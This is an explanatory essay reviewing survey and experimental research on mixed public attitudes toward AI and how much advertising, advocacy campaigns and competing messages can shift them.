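# Mixed public attitudes toward AI and how far persuasion campaigns can move them

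## What it means to have mixed feelings about AI

Many people both expect good things from artificial intelligence (AI) and fear it. Their opinions matter to AI companies, which advertise to them, to advocacy groups, which campaign for stricter rules, and to legislators, who cite polls when debating those rules. People also ask chatbots about politics and technology, and the answers may shift their opinions. How far advertising, campaigns and chatbots can move the public depends partly on what kind of opinions people already hold.

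In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults in late June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, a question it has repeated since 2021. Of these adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited".

Some of the 37% surely have mixed feelings about AI, but others may not. A radiologist who relies on AI to catch tumors and worries about losing her job would pick that answer. So might someone who finds the subject dull, or someone who has never thought about it and picks the option that sounds safest. Pew Research Center offered no "neither" or "not sure" option, and only 1% gave no answer. Pew did offer "not sure" on another question in the same survey, about whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 14% chose it. That figure can't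 be applied directly to the question about feelings, because forecasting 20 years ahead is harder than reporting one's own feelings. But it does suggest that some of the 37% would have chosen "neither" or "not sure" if they could have.

The comparative wording also hides mixed feelings among people who gave other answers. Someone who is very worried and fairly excited, for example, correctly belongs among the 52%. The share of Americans with mixed feelings about AI could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

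### The terms

Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, starts from the standard psychological definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favor or disfavor. Attitude strength is how long the attitude lasts, how well it resists change and how far it guides behavior. Strength is separate from direction, so two people can both tell a pollster that they are against AI, and the one with the weaker attitude may give the opposite answer next month.

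Ambivalence means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time. Researchers often call this "objective" ambivalence, and call the experience of being torn "subjective" or felt ambivalence. A person can hold a mixed attitude for years without feeling torn, because the positive and negative evaluations seldom come to mind together.

People who are indifferent have no strong positive or negative evaluations. Survey respondents with a nonattitude have no real opinion and make one up because the survey requires an answer.

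The evidence is mixed on whether ambivalence makes an attitude weak. Ng et al. (2022) cite work in which ambivalent attitudes lasted less well and had less influence on behavior. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, cite a later analysis in which ambivalent attitudes predicted behavior less well than one-sided ones only among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. Among people who thought they knew little, ambivalent attitudes predicted behavior as well as one-sided ones did.

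### Why one scale is not enough

Most polls ask people to place their view of AI on a single scale from negative to positive. For example, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, asked respondents to choose a number from 1 (the risks of AI definitely outweigh the benefits) to 7 (the benefits definitely outweigh the risks). Someone who sees enormous benefits and enormous risks could choose 4, but so could someone who sees little of either. Researchers who know about this problem often have to use such data anyway. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes general evaluations of AI as often ambivalent, then analyzes answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a single question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

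A small experiment by Stapels and Eyssel, two psychologists at Bielefeld University in Germany, shows how much a single scale from negative to positive can miss. They compared robots with staplers, which they chose after a pilot study because people have no strong feelings about them. On a nine-point scale from negative to positive, 45 people, nearly all students, gave robots an average of 5.89 and staplers 5.80, which a statistical test treated as equivalent. The same people then rated the good side of each object while ignoring the bad, and the bad side while ignoring the good. They also rated how conflicted, indecisive and mixed they felt about each object, from 1 to 9. These ratings averaged 5.70 for robots and 2.99 for staplers.

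With only forty-five students and two nouns, the study cannot show how common ambivalence about robots is. But one clear case is enough to show that a rating near the middle of a single scale is not evidence of indifference. Stapels and Eyssel also suggest, though they did not test it, that an indifferent person might welcome more good news about robots, while an ambivalent person, who has already heard it, may get more from information about their specific worry.

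The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale is a widely used measure of attitudes toward AI. Schepman and Rodway, two psychologists at the University of Chester, presented it in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They wrote 16 favorable and 16 unfavorable statements about AI, and in May 2019 they asked 99 people in Britain, nearly all of them employed, how much they agreed with each. Eighty-six people agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that its rise threatens people's job security, so at least 62 must have agreed with both (86 + 75 − 99).

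The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements by how closely people's answers to them are correlated. They kept 20 statements in two groups, 12 positive and 8 negative. If the groups were opposite ends of a single scale, a person's score on one would predict their score on the other. After the researchers reversed the scoring of the negative statements so that a high score always meant a favorable view, the correlation between the two scores was .59. The scores were therefore related, but about two-thirds of the variation in each was unexplained by the other. Schepman and Rodway recommend against averaging the two into an overall score.

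Apparent ambivalence about AI may partly reflect how people answer surveys. Some people agree with nearly any survey statement, so they look ambivalent because they endorse both positive and negative statements about AI. Also, agreeing that AI threatens jobs expresses a belief about the labor market, which a person can hold without much worry.

Still, the two-part pattern has turned up repeatedly. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found it using ten statements and a representative British sample of 500. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found it among 704 Hungarians, most of them young women. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* introduced a separate questionnaire, tested it on 604 Americans, and also concluded that positive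 and negative attitudes to AI are distinct.

Researchers don't always measure positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. Of the 51 studies of AI attitude scales that Olpak reviewed, 22 used two dimensions (not always a positive and a negative one) and nine used only one. Some researchers also combine the positive and negative parts of the Chester scale into one score. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses*, for example, uses a total that runs from 20 to 100. A nurse who strongly agrees with every statement, positive and negative, scores 68, close to the 60 scored by a nurse who answers "neutral" throughout.

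Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking two questions. Ipsos, a polling company, asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make people nervous. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 64% of people in Asia-Pacific are excited and 52% are nervous. These figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% feel both. In North America the figures are 29% and 65%, which could be entirely different people, but Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that in many cases the same people feel both emotions. Ipsos' 29% is much higher than Pew's 9%. The two polls differ in wording and population, but part of the gap probably comes from people who are excited about AI but even more worried about it, because Ipsos counts them as excited and Pew does not.

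This doesn't show that most people in the middle of a poll are conflicted, and some evidence suggests they aren't. *Beyond Positive or Negative* grouped first-year business students by their overall pattern of answers. One group rated both AI's capability and its threat high, while another, labeled "detached", rated both low. A similar study of psychology students and trainee therapists, *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students*, classed only 8.8% as "ambivalent", while 37.3% gave moderate answers to almost everything. Students are a poor stand-in for the American public, but these results suggest that the Pew 37% could easily include many people who are indifferent rather than torn.

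### Putting a number on a mixed attitude

Once researchers have separate positive and negative ratings, they usually combine them with the Griffin index, a formula from a 1995 chapter by Thompson, Zanna and Griffin:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is how positive the person's evaluation is, N is how negative it is, and |P − N| is the gap between the two, whichever is larger. The first half of the formula grows with the strength of the feelings. The second half subtracts for lopsidedness. With ratings from 0 to 4 it works like this:

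| Person | P | N | Average | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feelings both ways | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Faint feelings both ways | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure enthusiast | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The first two people would both fall at the midpoint of a single scale from negative to positive, but the index puts them three points apart. The enthusiast's −2 is the lowest possible score and represents a completely one-sided attitude.

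The formula can give the same score to people with very different attitudes. Someone with P = 4 and N = 2 scores 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the person with faint feelings both ways. Nonattitudes are a worse problem, because a respondent with no opinion who ticks the middle box twice (P = 2, N = 2) scores 2 and so looks more ambivalent than either of them. Separate ratings help to distinguish conflict from indifference, but they don't show whether a respondent made up an answer.

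People with a high index do tend to feel somewhat torn. In earlier work that Ng et al. cite, the correlation between scores from such formulas and felt ambivalence was between .36 and .52, so the formulas accounted for at most 27% of the differences in how torn people felt. In Ng et al.'s own five studies, on flu vaccination and sweetened drinks, the correlation ranged from .09, which is close to zero, to .69.

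Part of the reason seems to be what a person has in mind when answering. In one study, 136 Singaporean students rated the good and bad of flu vaccination and then read a message in favor of it. Students with a higher index tended to feel more torn if they had read a factual message, but not if they had read an emotional one. People tend to judge vaccination on facts, and a message of the matching kind may bring their conflicting reactions to the surface. Two later studies found the effect mainly among people who disagreed with the message.

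People can also feel more torn without reporting a more even mix of positive and negative thoughts. In *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), 163 students read about a home robot that either waited for commands or acted on its own initiative. Those who read about the independent robot felt more torn, but the mix of thoughts they reported was no different. The difference in feeling was no longer statistically significant after controlling for each student's commitment to technology, so the evidence is weak. Anyone who claims that ambivalent people are easy to persuade has to specify whether they mean people who feel torn or people who have mixed thoughts, and Pew's question doesn't cleanly measure either.

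### How researchers measure persuasion

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from survey experiments. The researcher splits respondents at random, shows one group a message and the other something unrelated or nothing, and then asks everyone the same question. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference in their answers beyond sampling noise is the effect of the message. But the setting is artificial. Respondents read the message because they are paid to, and they don't hear the other side's reply afterward.

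A field experiment randomizes who receives a message in ordinary life. Some households get a leaflet, or some towns get advertisements, and the researcher later compares them with those that did not. The effects are usually smaller, partly because many people who receive a message never read it. If a leaflet moves its readers by 5 percentage points and one household in ten reads it, the average shift across all the households that received it is half a point. A shift that small is very hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 points either way.

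If support rises from 50% to 55% of people, it has risen by 5 percentage points. For answers on a scale, researchers often report the shift in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how much people's answers vary. Suppose the answers to a seven-point question about AI's benefits and risks have an SD of 1.5. A message that raises the average by 0.3 then has an effect of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 58% of the people who did not. On a yes-or-no question near an even split, 5 percentage points is about 0.1 SD.

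By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels are not strict. For example, Stapels and Eyssel describe a difference of 0.50 between robots and staplers on the Griffin index as large.

Many people's opinions on AI are near the boundary between two survey answers, so small changes in opinion can produce large changes in the results. Someone whose excitement and concern are both 3 out of 4 is "equally concerned and excited", but if their concern rises to 4, they become "more concerned than excited". If one in ten of Pew's respondents made that change, the share who are more concerned than excited would rise from 52% to 62%.

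Many survey experiments measure a message's effect minutes after people receive it, while the argument is still fresh, and that effect may be gone within a week. Checking whether it lasts requires surveying the same people again days or months later, which costs money, and some of them do not respond.

Some researchers and campaigners think opinion on AI is easy to change. They think people with mixed feelings or no settled view answer questions about it based on whatever reason comes to mind first, so whoever reaches them most often can change their opinions a lot. Others think opinion is firmly rooted in people's values, their trust in companies and institutions, and their own experience of the technology, so even expensive campaigns shift it only a little and not for long.

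## The case that opinion on AI is soft and easily moved

The argument that opinion on AI is easy to change rests mostly on older research into politics. When political scientists interview the same people more than once, many contradict their earlier answers.

In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions on policy questions and nearly everyone else answered at random. He had studied Americans who answered the same questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. People's first answers were also as good a guide to their third answers as their second answers were. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been the better guide. Converse estimated that fewer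 than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He described the rest as having "nonattitudes". According to Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), he thought such people chose an answer out of politeness to the interviewer.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency to vague questions instead. Someone with a steady, mildly cautious view may still answer a vague question differently on different days. If half the variation in answers is such noise, two rounds of answers will correlate at only about .5 even if nobody has changed their mind. Steady opinions plus noise would also explain Converse's puzzle, because the first and second answers would predict the third equally well. When Achen corrected for his estimate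 of this noise, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

If Achen was right that vague questions make survey answers unstable, people whose answers change from one survey to the next may still hold opinions that no campaign can shift. One test is to compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little, since vague questions should affect both groups but nonattitudes should be found mostly in the second. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, recounts that Achen found almost no difference between the groups, but that later researchers with richer data usually found one. Political knowledge explained only some of the instability, so Converse and Achen were probably both partly right.

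### Too many opinions rather than none

Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have reasons on both sides of an issue and answer with whichever reasons come to mind. They describe a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher didn't mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big. The teacher had real opinions both times and showed no sign of feeling torn.

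The teacher took part in a 1987 survey that twice asked several hundred Americans, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Of the respondents who explained each answer just after giving it, 36% to 48% showed some conflict, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who talked through the issue before answering.

People with conflicting reasons were also more likely to change their answers. Among those who explained their answers afterward, 87% to 96% of people whose reasons all pointed one way gave the same answer in both months, compared with 50% to 59% of people whose reasons were evenly split, though the evenly split group had at most 11 people on any issue. These figures probably overstate the evidence for the theory, because someone who has just switched sides will naturally give reasons for the new side. When people gave their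 reasons before answering, the gap was smaller, with 73% to 88% of the first group and 54% to 63% of the second giving the same answer both times. Zaller and Feldman attribute the smaller gap to errors in classifying what people said.

Whether people gave conflicting reasons within a single interview was almost no help in predicting who would later change their answers. Like the teacher, many people gave one set of reasons in May and the opposite set in June. If opinion on AI works the same way, a one-off poll such as Pew's can't identify the people most likely to change their answers, some of whom will sound quite sure of themselves.

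### The Receive-Accept-Sample model

Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* added an account of where people's reasons come from. He called each reason a consideration, which the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* defines as anything that might lead a person to decide an issue one way or the other. The model has three steps:

1. Receive. A person has to come across a message and understand it. People who follow an issue closely are more likely to do so. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, note that the intensity of the message matters too.
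2. Accept. People reject arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, an MIT lecture, sums up the consequence: uninformed people generally accept whatever reaches them. Each accepted argument becomes a consideration.
3. Sample. When a pollster asks a question, the person averages over the considerations that come to mind. Recent ones are more likely to come to mind.

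Suppose someone has six favorable considerations about AI and four unfavorable ones, and answers a poll question based on whichever comes to mind first, with each equally likely. They will answer favorably 60% of the time. They will give the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), yet polls of thousands of such people would consistently show about 60% support. If a campaign gave each person three more unfavorable considerations, support would fall to 6 in 13, or about 46%.

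Persuasion is less simple than this example suggests, because the result depends on how many considerations people have and how many they consult. The table compares three people before and after the same campaign. In the last column, each person draws three considerations at random and sides with the majority of them.

| Person | Considerations before the campaign | Favorable answers, drawing one | Favorable answers, drawing three |
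|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, knows little | 6 for, 4 against | 60% → 46% | 67% → 44% |
| One-sided, knows little | 10 for, 0 against | 100% → 77% | 100% → 89% |
| Mixed, knows a lot | 60 for, 40 against | 60% → 58% | 65% → 62% |

If people base their answer on only one consideration, a one-sided person moves further than a mixed person who knows equally little, so having mixed considerations doesn't by itself make someone easier to move. Mixed people are easier to move if people weigh several considerations before answering, or if one-sided people reject the campaign's arguments. Knowing little makes people easier to move in either case, because three new considerations are a larger addition to ten than to a hundred.

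The model also implies that easily moved opinions can move back, so a campaign has large and lasting effects only if it keeps going and nobody answers it. If each new consideration is twice as likely to come to mind while it is fresh, favorable answers drop at first to 6 in 16, about 38%, and then recover to 46% once the considerations are no longer fresh. If the other side replies with three favorable considerations of its own, favorable answers recover to 9 in 16, about 56%.

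These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has counted people's considerations about AI, and in reality some matter more than others. Zaller now thinks his book overstated how much political leaders shape opinion. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters readily adopt their party's positions but give them little weight when they vote. So a campaign could move the polls on AI without changing what voters demand from politicians.

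### Why mixed feelings might make people easier to persuade

Psychologists have tested more directly whether ambivalent people are easier to persuade. Ng, Hynie and MacDonald (2012), in *Culture Moderates the Pliability of Ambivalent Attitudes*, describe an experiment that Armitage and Conner published in 2000. Hospital workers read either an argument for low-fat diets or basic information about them. Among highly ambivalent workers, those who read the argument ended up significantly more favorable to the diets than those who didn't. Among less ambivalent workers, the argument made no difference. Another study in Armitage and Conner's paper found that ambivalent attitudes were no less stable over time than other attitudes. An ambivalent attitude may therefore stay the same as long as nobody tries to change it, and a flat trend in the polls would not show that opinion is firm.

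One explanation is that feeling torn is unpleasant, so ambivalent people pay close attention to a message that could settle the matter. Maio, Bell and Esses found in 1996 that ambivalent readers were persuaded more by strong arguments for immigration from Hong Kong than by weak ones. On this account, an AI company should persuade people who are torn if it offers a good argument, but not if it offers only a slogan.

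Another explanation is that ambivalent people can easily think of reasons on both sides, so a small reminder can change their answers. In Zaller and Feldman's account of one study, an earlier question in the survey shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. The shift ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defense spending. Other respondents didn't shift at all. Because the people who shifted cared about the issue, a lack of opinion doesn't fully explain the effect.

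The link between ambivalence and persuasion doesn't appear in every group, however. Ng and colleagues had 131 Canadian students of European descent and 87 of East Asian descent read persuasive essays about dormitories and silk. More ambivalent students changed their attitudes more, but only among those of European descent. The researchers had expected this because earlier studies suggested that East Asians are more comfortable with contradiction. Canadian students are weak evidence about Asia, but Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness about AI overlap most clearly in Asia-Pacific, and these mixed feelings may not make opinion there easy to move.

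Ambivalent people may also change their answers without changing much else. In *Bending without breaking*, Cavazza and Butera (2008) told 131 Italian students, nearly all of whom favored traffic restrictions, that most of their fellow students thought restrictions did nothing for pollution. Highly ambivalent students moved further toward the supposed majority on the traffic question, but less ambivalent students moved further on a related question the message hadn't mentioned, whether to ban diesel fuel. Cavazza and Butera suggest that ambivalent people can avoid deeper change by voicing whichever side of their attitude agrees with the people around them. If so, an advertisement about AI in medicine might raise approval of that use without changing opinions on regulation.

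### Mixed feelings may end in extreme views

If being torn is unpleasant, people could also escape it by exaggerating one side of what they already think. Webb (2025) argues in *In two minds* that conflicting information can polarize a public this way. She expects this most when people face too much information, feel pressure to decide, or feel that others look down on them for being undecided. Webb offers this as a theory to be tested, but an older experiment fits the part about stigma. Cavazza and Butera report that Bell and Esses found in 2002 that after ambivalent people read a message, their attitudes toward Native people in Canada became more extreme, but only if the researchers had led them to see ambivalence as bad.

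In that case, opinion would be easily moved, but not in the way a campaign hopes. Some people who both like and fear AI would become enthusiasts and others would become opponents, whichever side spent more. Average opinion might hardly change, even though few people would still have mixed views.

How people with mixed attitudes respond to persuasion may depend on how even the mix is. Zhu (2025) found in her doctoral research, *Embracing the Dichotomy*, that people whose mixed evaluations leaned heavily to one side were more inclined to defend that side, while people with an even mix were more inclined to look for the right answer. By that logic, someone equally worried and excited about AI would tend to listen more than someone who is very worried and slightly excited. Zhu measured people's motives and how much effort they intended to put into reading, so the research doesn't show whether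 their opinions became more extreme.

Zaller's model also predicts polarization, but without discomfort as the cause. When two rival campaigns are equally visible and each has a party's backing, attentive voters accept their own party's arguments and reject the other's, so the best-informed people end up furthest apart.

### Why AI would be an easy case

Public opinion on AI looks soft, partly because most people know little about how AI works. They therefore have few considerations already in mind and little basis for rejecting a new one.

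The word "AI" also covers chatbots, tumor detection, hiring software and weapons. Someone who has just read about tumor detection and someone who has just read about a drone are in effect answering different questions. Achen's objection applies here too, since a question about "AI" is very vague and some of the resulting instability in answers would be noise.

Many of the harms that advocacy groups warn about are far from daily life. Converse found that people's answers were more stable on jobs and familiar social groups than on foreign policy. They were least stable on the proper roles of government and business, which is close to what pollsters ask about AI regulation. Job losses are a more familiar worry, so opinions about AI and work should be firmer than opinions about remote risks such as losing control of advanced systems.

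Finally, party positions on AI are newer and less settled than those on taxes and abortion, which Americans have had decades to learn. A Republican or Democrat who hears an argument about AI often can't tell whether it comes from their own side, and in Zaller's model people who can't tell don't resist it. Opinion could therefore become harder to move once the parties take clear and opposing positions, because voters would have a reason to reject the other side's arguments.

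### What would count against this view

A steady national average is compatible with soft opinion, as the worked example showed, and so is a campaign that fails against an equally loud opponent. Without firmer predictions, almost any result would fit. If opinion on AI really is soft, researchers should find the following:

- When they interview the same people months apart, many switch sides on AI, especially those who know little about it. If most people keep to one side once researchers allow for vague questions, opinion is firmer than this view claims.
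- Small changes in the wording or order of questions shift answers about AI a lot, mainly among people with mixed evaluations.
- A single one-sided message moves opinion by a clearly measurable amount, and moves ambivalent people more than others. If it moves everyone equally, ambivalence is not what makes opinion soft.
- Effects shrink once a message is no longer fresh or the other side replies.
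- A long, well-funded campaign that reaches people and meets little opposition changes the average. If several such campaigns leave opinion where it was, that would be the most damaging result, because these are the conditions in which soft opinion should move most.

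## The case that opinion on AI is anchored and hard to buy

The case for firm public opinion starts from national totals, which can barely move even when many people change their survey answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice in identical words between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion changed by less than 6 percentage points, about the smallest change that sampling error couldn't easily explain. Of the larger changes, 44% were under 10 points. Opinion also rarely swung back and forth, doing so on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to check.

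### How wavering cancels out

Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 favor strict rules for AI and 400 oppose them. Whenever they are polled, a random one in five on each side gives the wrong answer, out of inattention or because of a passing thought. In a poll of the whole town, 120 supporters would say they oppose the rules and 80 opponents would say they favor them, so the poll would show 560 people in favor. A second poll a month later would also show 560, but about 320 people would have changed their answers, 160 in each direction.

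Random mistakes don't cancel out completely even here, since the poll shows 56% support and the true figure is 60%. On a yes-or-no question, they pull the result toward an even split because the larger side has more people who can make them.

Errors that lean one way are a much bigger problem. Suppose an advertising campaign leads 30% of the supporters to give the wrong answer, but only 10% of the opponents. The poll loses 180 supporters and gains 40 opponents, so it shows 460 in favor. The majority for strict rules has disappeared, although nobody's underlying view has changed. Polling a bigger town would give the same misleading result.

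Page and Shapiro also claim that the public as a whole can be wiser than its members. If each person has a 55% chance of judging a policy correctly, and everyone judges independently, the majority of 101 people has about an 84% chance of being right, and the majority of 1,001 has a chance of over 99%. But if all 1,001 rely on the same misleading news report, they will tend to be wrong together. Page and Shapiro worried about this, and suspected that American news leaned toward business, the government of the day and the status quo.

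### Whether steady totals mean firm opinions

In Zaller's model, totals can stay steady even when individuals waver, so steady totals don't show that people hold firm opinions. Better evidence comes from a 2008 study, described in *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (Druckman and Leeper, 2011), in which Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same subject. Averaging removes much of the noise, and individuals' opinions then turned out to be stable as well.

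Page and Shapiro also argue that opinion changes for good reasons. For example, support for spending on the space program fell during recessions, and acceptance of legal abortion grew after people learned that thalidomide and rubella caused birth defects. They could explain all but a very few of 556 significant changes by events, social trends or new information. *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (Erikson, 2012) likewise finds American politics more rational and predictable in the aggregate.

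This part of the argument is weaker than the figures on stability. Page and Shapiro looked for explanations after they knew which way opinion had moved, and almost any change will follow some event that seems to explain it. Such an event would be especially easy to find for AI, which is in the news so often. Page and Shapiro also found that experts and commentators on television news were associated with very large changes in opinion, and they asked who funds and selects those experts. An AI company that couldn't change public opinion with advertisements might still influence it by funding the people journalists quote.

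### How little election campaigns persuade

The best evidence that opinion is hard to buy comes from elections, where campaigns have strong incentives to find messages that work. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier studies, mostly field experiments, and added nine of their own. The earlier studies covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, which had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points in the last two months before a general election, or about one vote for every 800 people. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points, with the top of the range equal to about one vote for every 175 people.

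In Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassers from the organization Working America talked to voters at their doors. They randomly gave each voter either a pitch for a candidate or an unrelated message, then surveyed both groups. Everyone in the comparison had answered the door, so the effect couldn't be small just because people never received the message. When Kalla and Broockman combined their new results with earlier ones, conversations in person or by phone in the last two months of a campaign had an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval that included zero.

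Earlier in a campaign, canvassers sometimes persuaded people, but not for long. In Ohio in late August 2016, a conversation raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 points. By election day, the researchers found no effect among the same voters.

Kalla and Broockman think these results arise because voters near an election have already heard the arguments they care about and can rely on the candidates' party labels. Campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the results, because the opposing campaign didn't know which voters had heard the pitch and so couldn't reply only to them.

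Advertisements look almost as weak. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* reports 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers showed people one or two real campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement, and surveyed them right afterward. On average, a campaign advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the researchers couldn't distinguish the second effect from zero. Independents didn't move detectably more than Democrats or Republicans.

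However, these experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a race that already had hundreds of thousands of airings, so they don't rule out a large effect from a big budget. If ten advertisements each moved voting intentions by 0.7 points and the effects added up without fading, the total would be 7 points. Coppock and colleagues don't know whether effects add up this way. They found that advertisements worked about as well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere, so later advertisements may be nearly as effective as earlier ones.

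### Why AI may be different from an election

If party labels and familiarity make voters hard to persuade, campaigns should do better without them. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03, in votes on ballot measures, where the ballot shows no party label. Their work in North Carolina offers a closer comparison because canvassers handed out leaflets about two races on the same visits. The leaflets raised support by 0.18 SD, or about 9 points, in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. In the race for governor, the estimate was 0.07 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The margins of error were wide, so the difference between the two races could be partly chance.

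Less prominent races also seem easier to influence, even when candidates have party labels. An article reposted by The Democratic Strategist reports that television advertisements have larger, though still small, effects in races below the top of the ticket.

Opinion on AI regulation is probably more like opinion on a ballot measure than opinion on presidential candidates, since the parties haven't settled their positions on AI. But people use AI and hear about it from friends and coworkers, which isn't true of an obscure redistricting proposal. The ballot-measure experiments also took place shortly before the vote, so they can't show whether the effects would last through a debate that goes on for years.

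Even a 3-point effect would only raise the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI from 52% to 55%, though it could decide a close vote on data centers.

### When both sides are heard

Most people hear more than one side of a public debate. In work by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, including a 2007 study, a frame, or way of presenting an issue, moved opinion when people heard it alone, but opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other when people heard both.

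Druckman and Leeper describe a later experiment by Chong and Druckman about the Patriot Act, a US law that expanded government surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. About 1,300 Americans took two surveys roughly ten days apart. Some read that the law helped stop terrorists, some read that it threatened civil liberties, and some read both. The researchers also used standard psychological techniques to lead some people to form strong opinions and others weak ones.

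People with weak opinions moved toward whichever frame they had just read, and they switched sides if they read the opposite frame in the second survey. Yet the group's average barely changed between surveys, from 4.40 to 4.38 on a seven-point scale, because similar numbers of people had moved in each direction.

People with strong opinions kept them after reading the opposite frame, and they rated its arguments as less effective. Those who read the frame in favor of the law first rated its effectiveness at 5.05 out of 7, while those who had already read the frame against it gave it 4.29. This supports the idea that firm opinions resist campaigns, but these people had taken their initial opinions from whichever frame the researchers showed them first. If opinion on AI hardens in the same way, a campaign that reaches people early could gain a lasting advantage.

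Researchers disagree about why competing frames offset each other. Sniderman and Theriault think hearing both sides leads people back to their own values. Zaller thinks each message still moves people, but in opposite directions, so the movements cancel. In a contest over AI, even a much smaller opposing campaign might protect people from the larger one if they return to their values, but the side with more money should gain ground if the movements cancel. Chong and Druckman tested the two explanations in 2007 and found that people were open to arguments from both sides and didn't simply go back to their earlier positions, which fits Zaller's explanation better.

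Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied campaigns over ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, and found that the public doesn't always get a balanced debate. Even when both sides campaign, one may have far more money and a better organization. Competition therefore protects opinion on AI only if critics and defenders of the industry can both be heard.

### When people distrust the sponsor

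People may also resist a message because of who is paying for it. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people learn over their lives what advertisers and politicians want and which tactics they use. When people recognize an attempt to influence them, they can use this knowledge to judge the message and the motive behind it. They may decide the sponsor is being fair, but if they distrust the sponsor, they tend to discount what it says.

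An AI company has an obvious financial interest in convincing people that its products are safe. People who notice this should give its safety claims less weight than the same claims from a university or a doctor. Page and Shapiro's research on television news fits this idea, since the politicians they list as moving opinion are popular presidents.

But the sponsor doesn't always make a measurable difference. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, ads from outside groups worked about as well as ads from the candidates' campaigns. The groups included super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Viewers may not have known who funded these groups, or may have distrusted the candidates just as much. Persuasion knowledge can protect people only if they recognize the sponsor and its motive, so an AI company could get around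 it by funding a group with a neutral name.

### Mixed feelings as a considered judgment

Mixed feelings about AI may reflect a correct understanding of its real benefits and risks, even though they have so far looked like a weakness that campaigns can exploit. A radiologist who values AI for catching tumors and fears for her job would have a less accurate view if she dismissed either the benefit or the risk.

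Stapels and Eyssel's suggestion about ambivalent people would apply to her. She would learn nothing new from more praise for tumor detection, but she might change her mind if she found out that hospitals using AI were hiring more radiologists.

People don't need much technical knowledge to reach a judgment like this. Page and Shapiro argue that people can form reasonable opinions on fairly technical issues from their own values and the views of people they trust. In their example, Americans didn't have to know the differences between Nicaragua and El Salvador to decide whether they wanted to help rebels overthrow a socialist government.

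Still, a reasonable opinion can be easy to move. Someone who has carefully weighed AI's benefits and risks and found them nearly equal may need only one more argument to change their answer in a poll. Druckman and Leeper point out that people with strong attitudes often dismiss good evidence against their views, while people with weaker attitudes can be more objective.

### What this view predicts

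If opinion on AI really is anchored, researchers should find the following:

- Most individuals stay on the same side over months or years once researchers average several questions to reduce noise.
- Lasting changes in the national total follow major events, new evidence or people's own experience with AI. To test this fairly, researchers should say in advance which events ought to move opinion, and in which direction.
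- Messages that repeat familiar points move ambivalent people no more than anyone else, while new information about a specific hope or worry can move them.
- A message persuades less when people know that an AI company paid for it.
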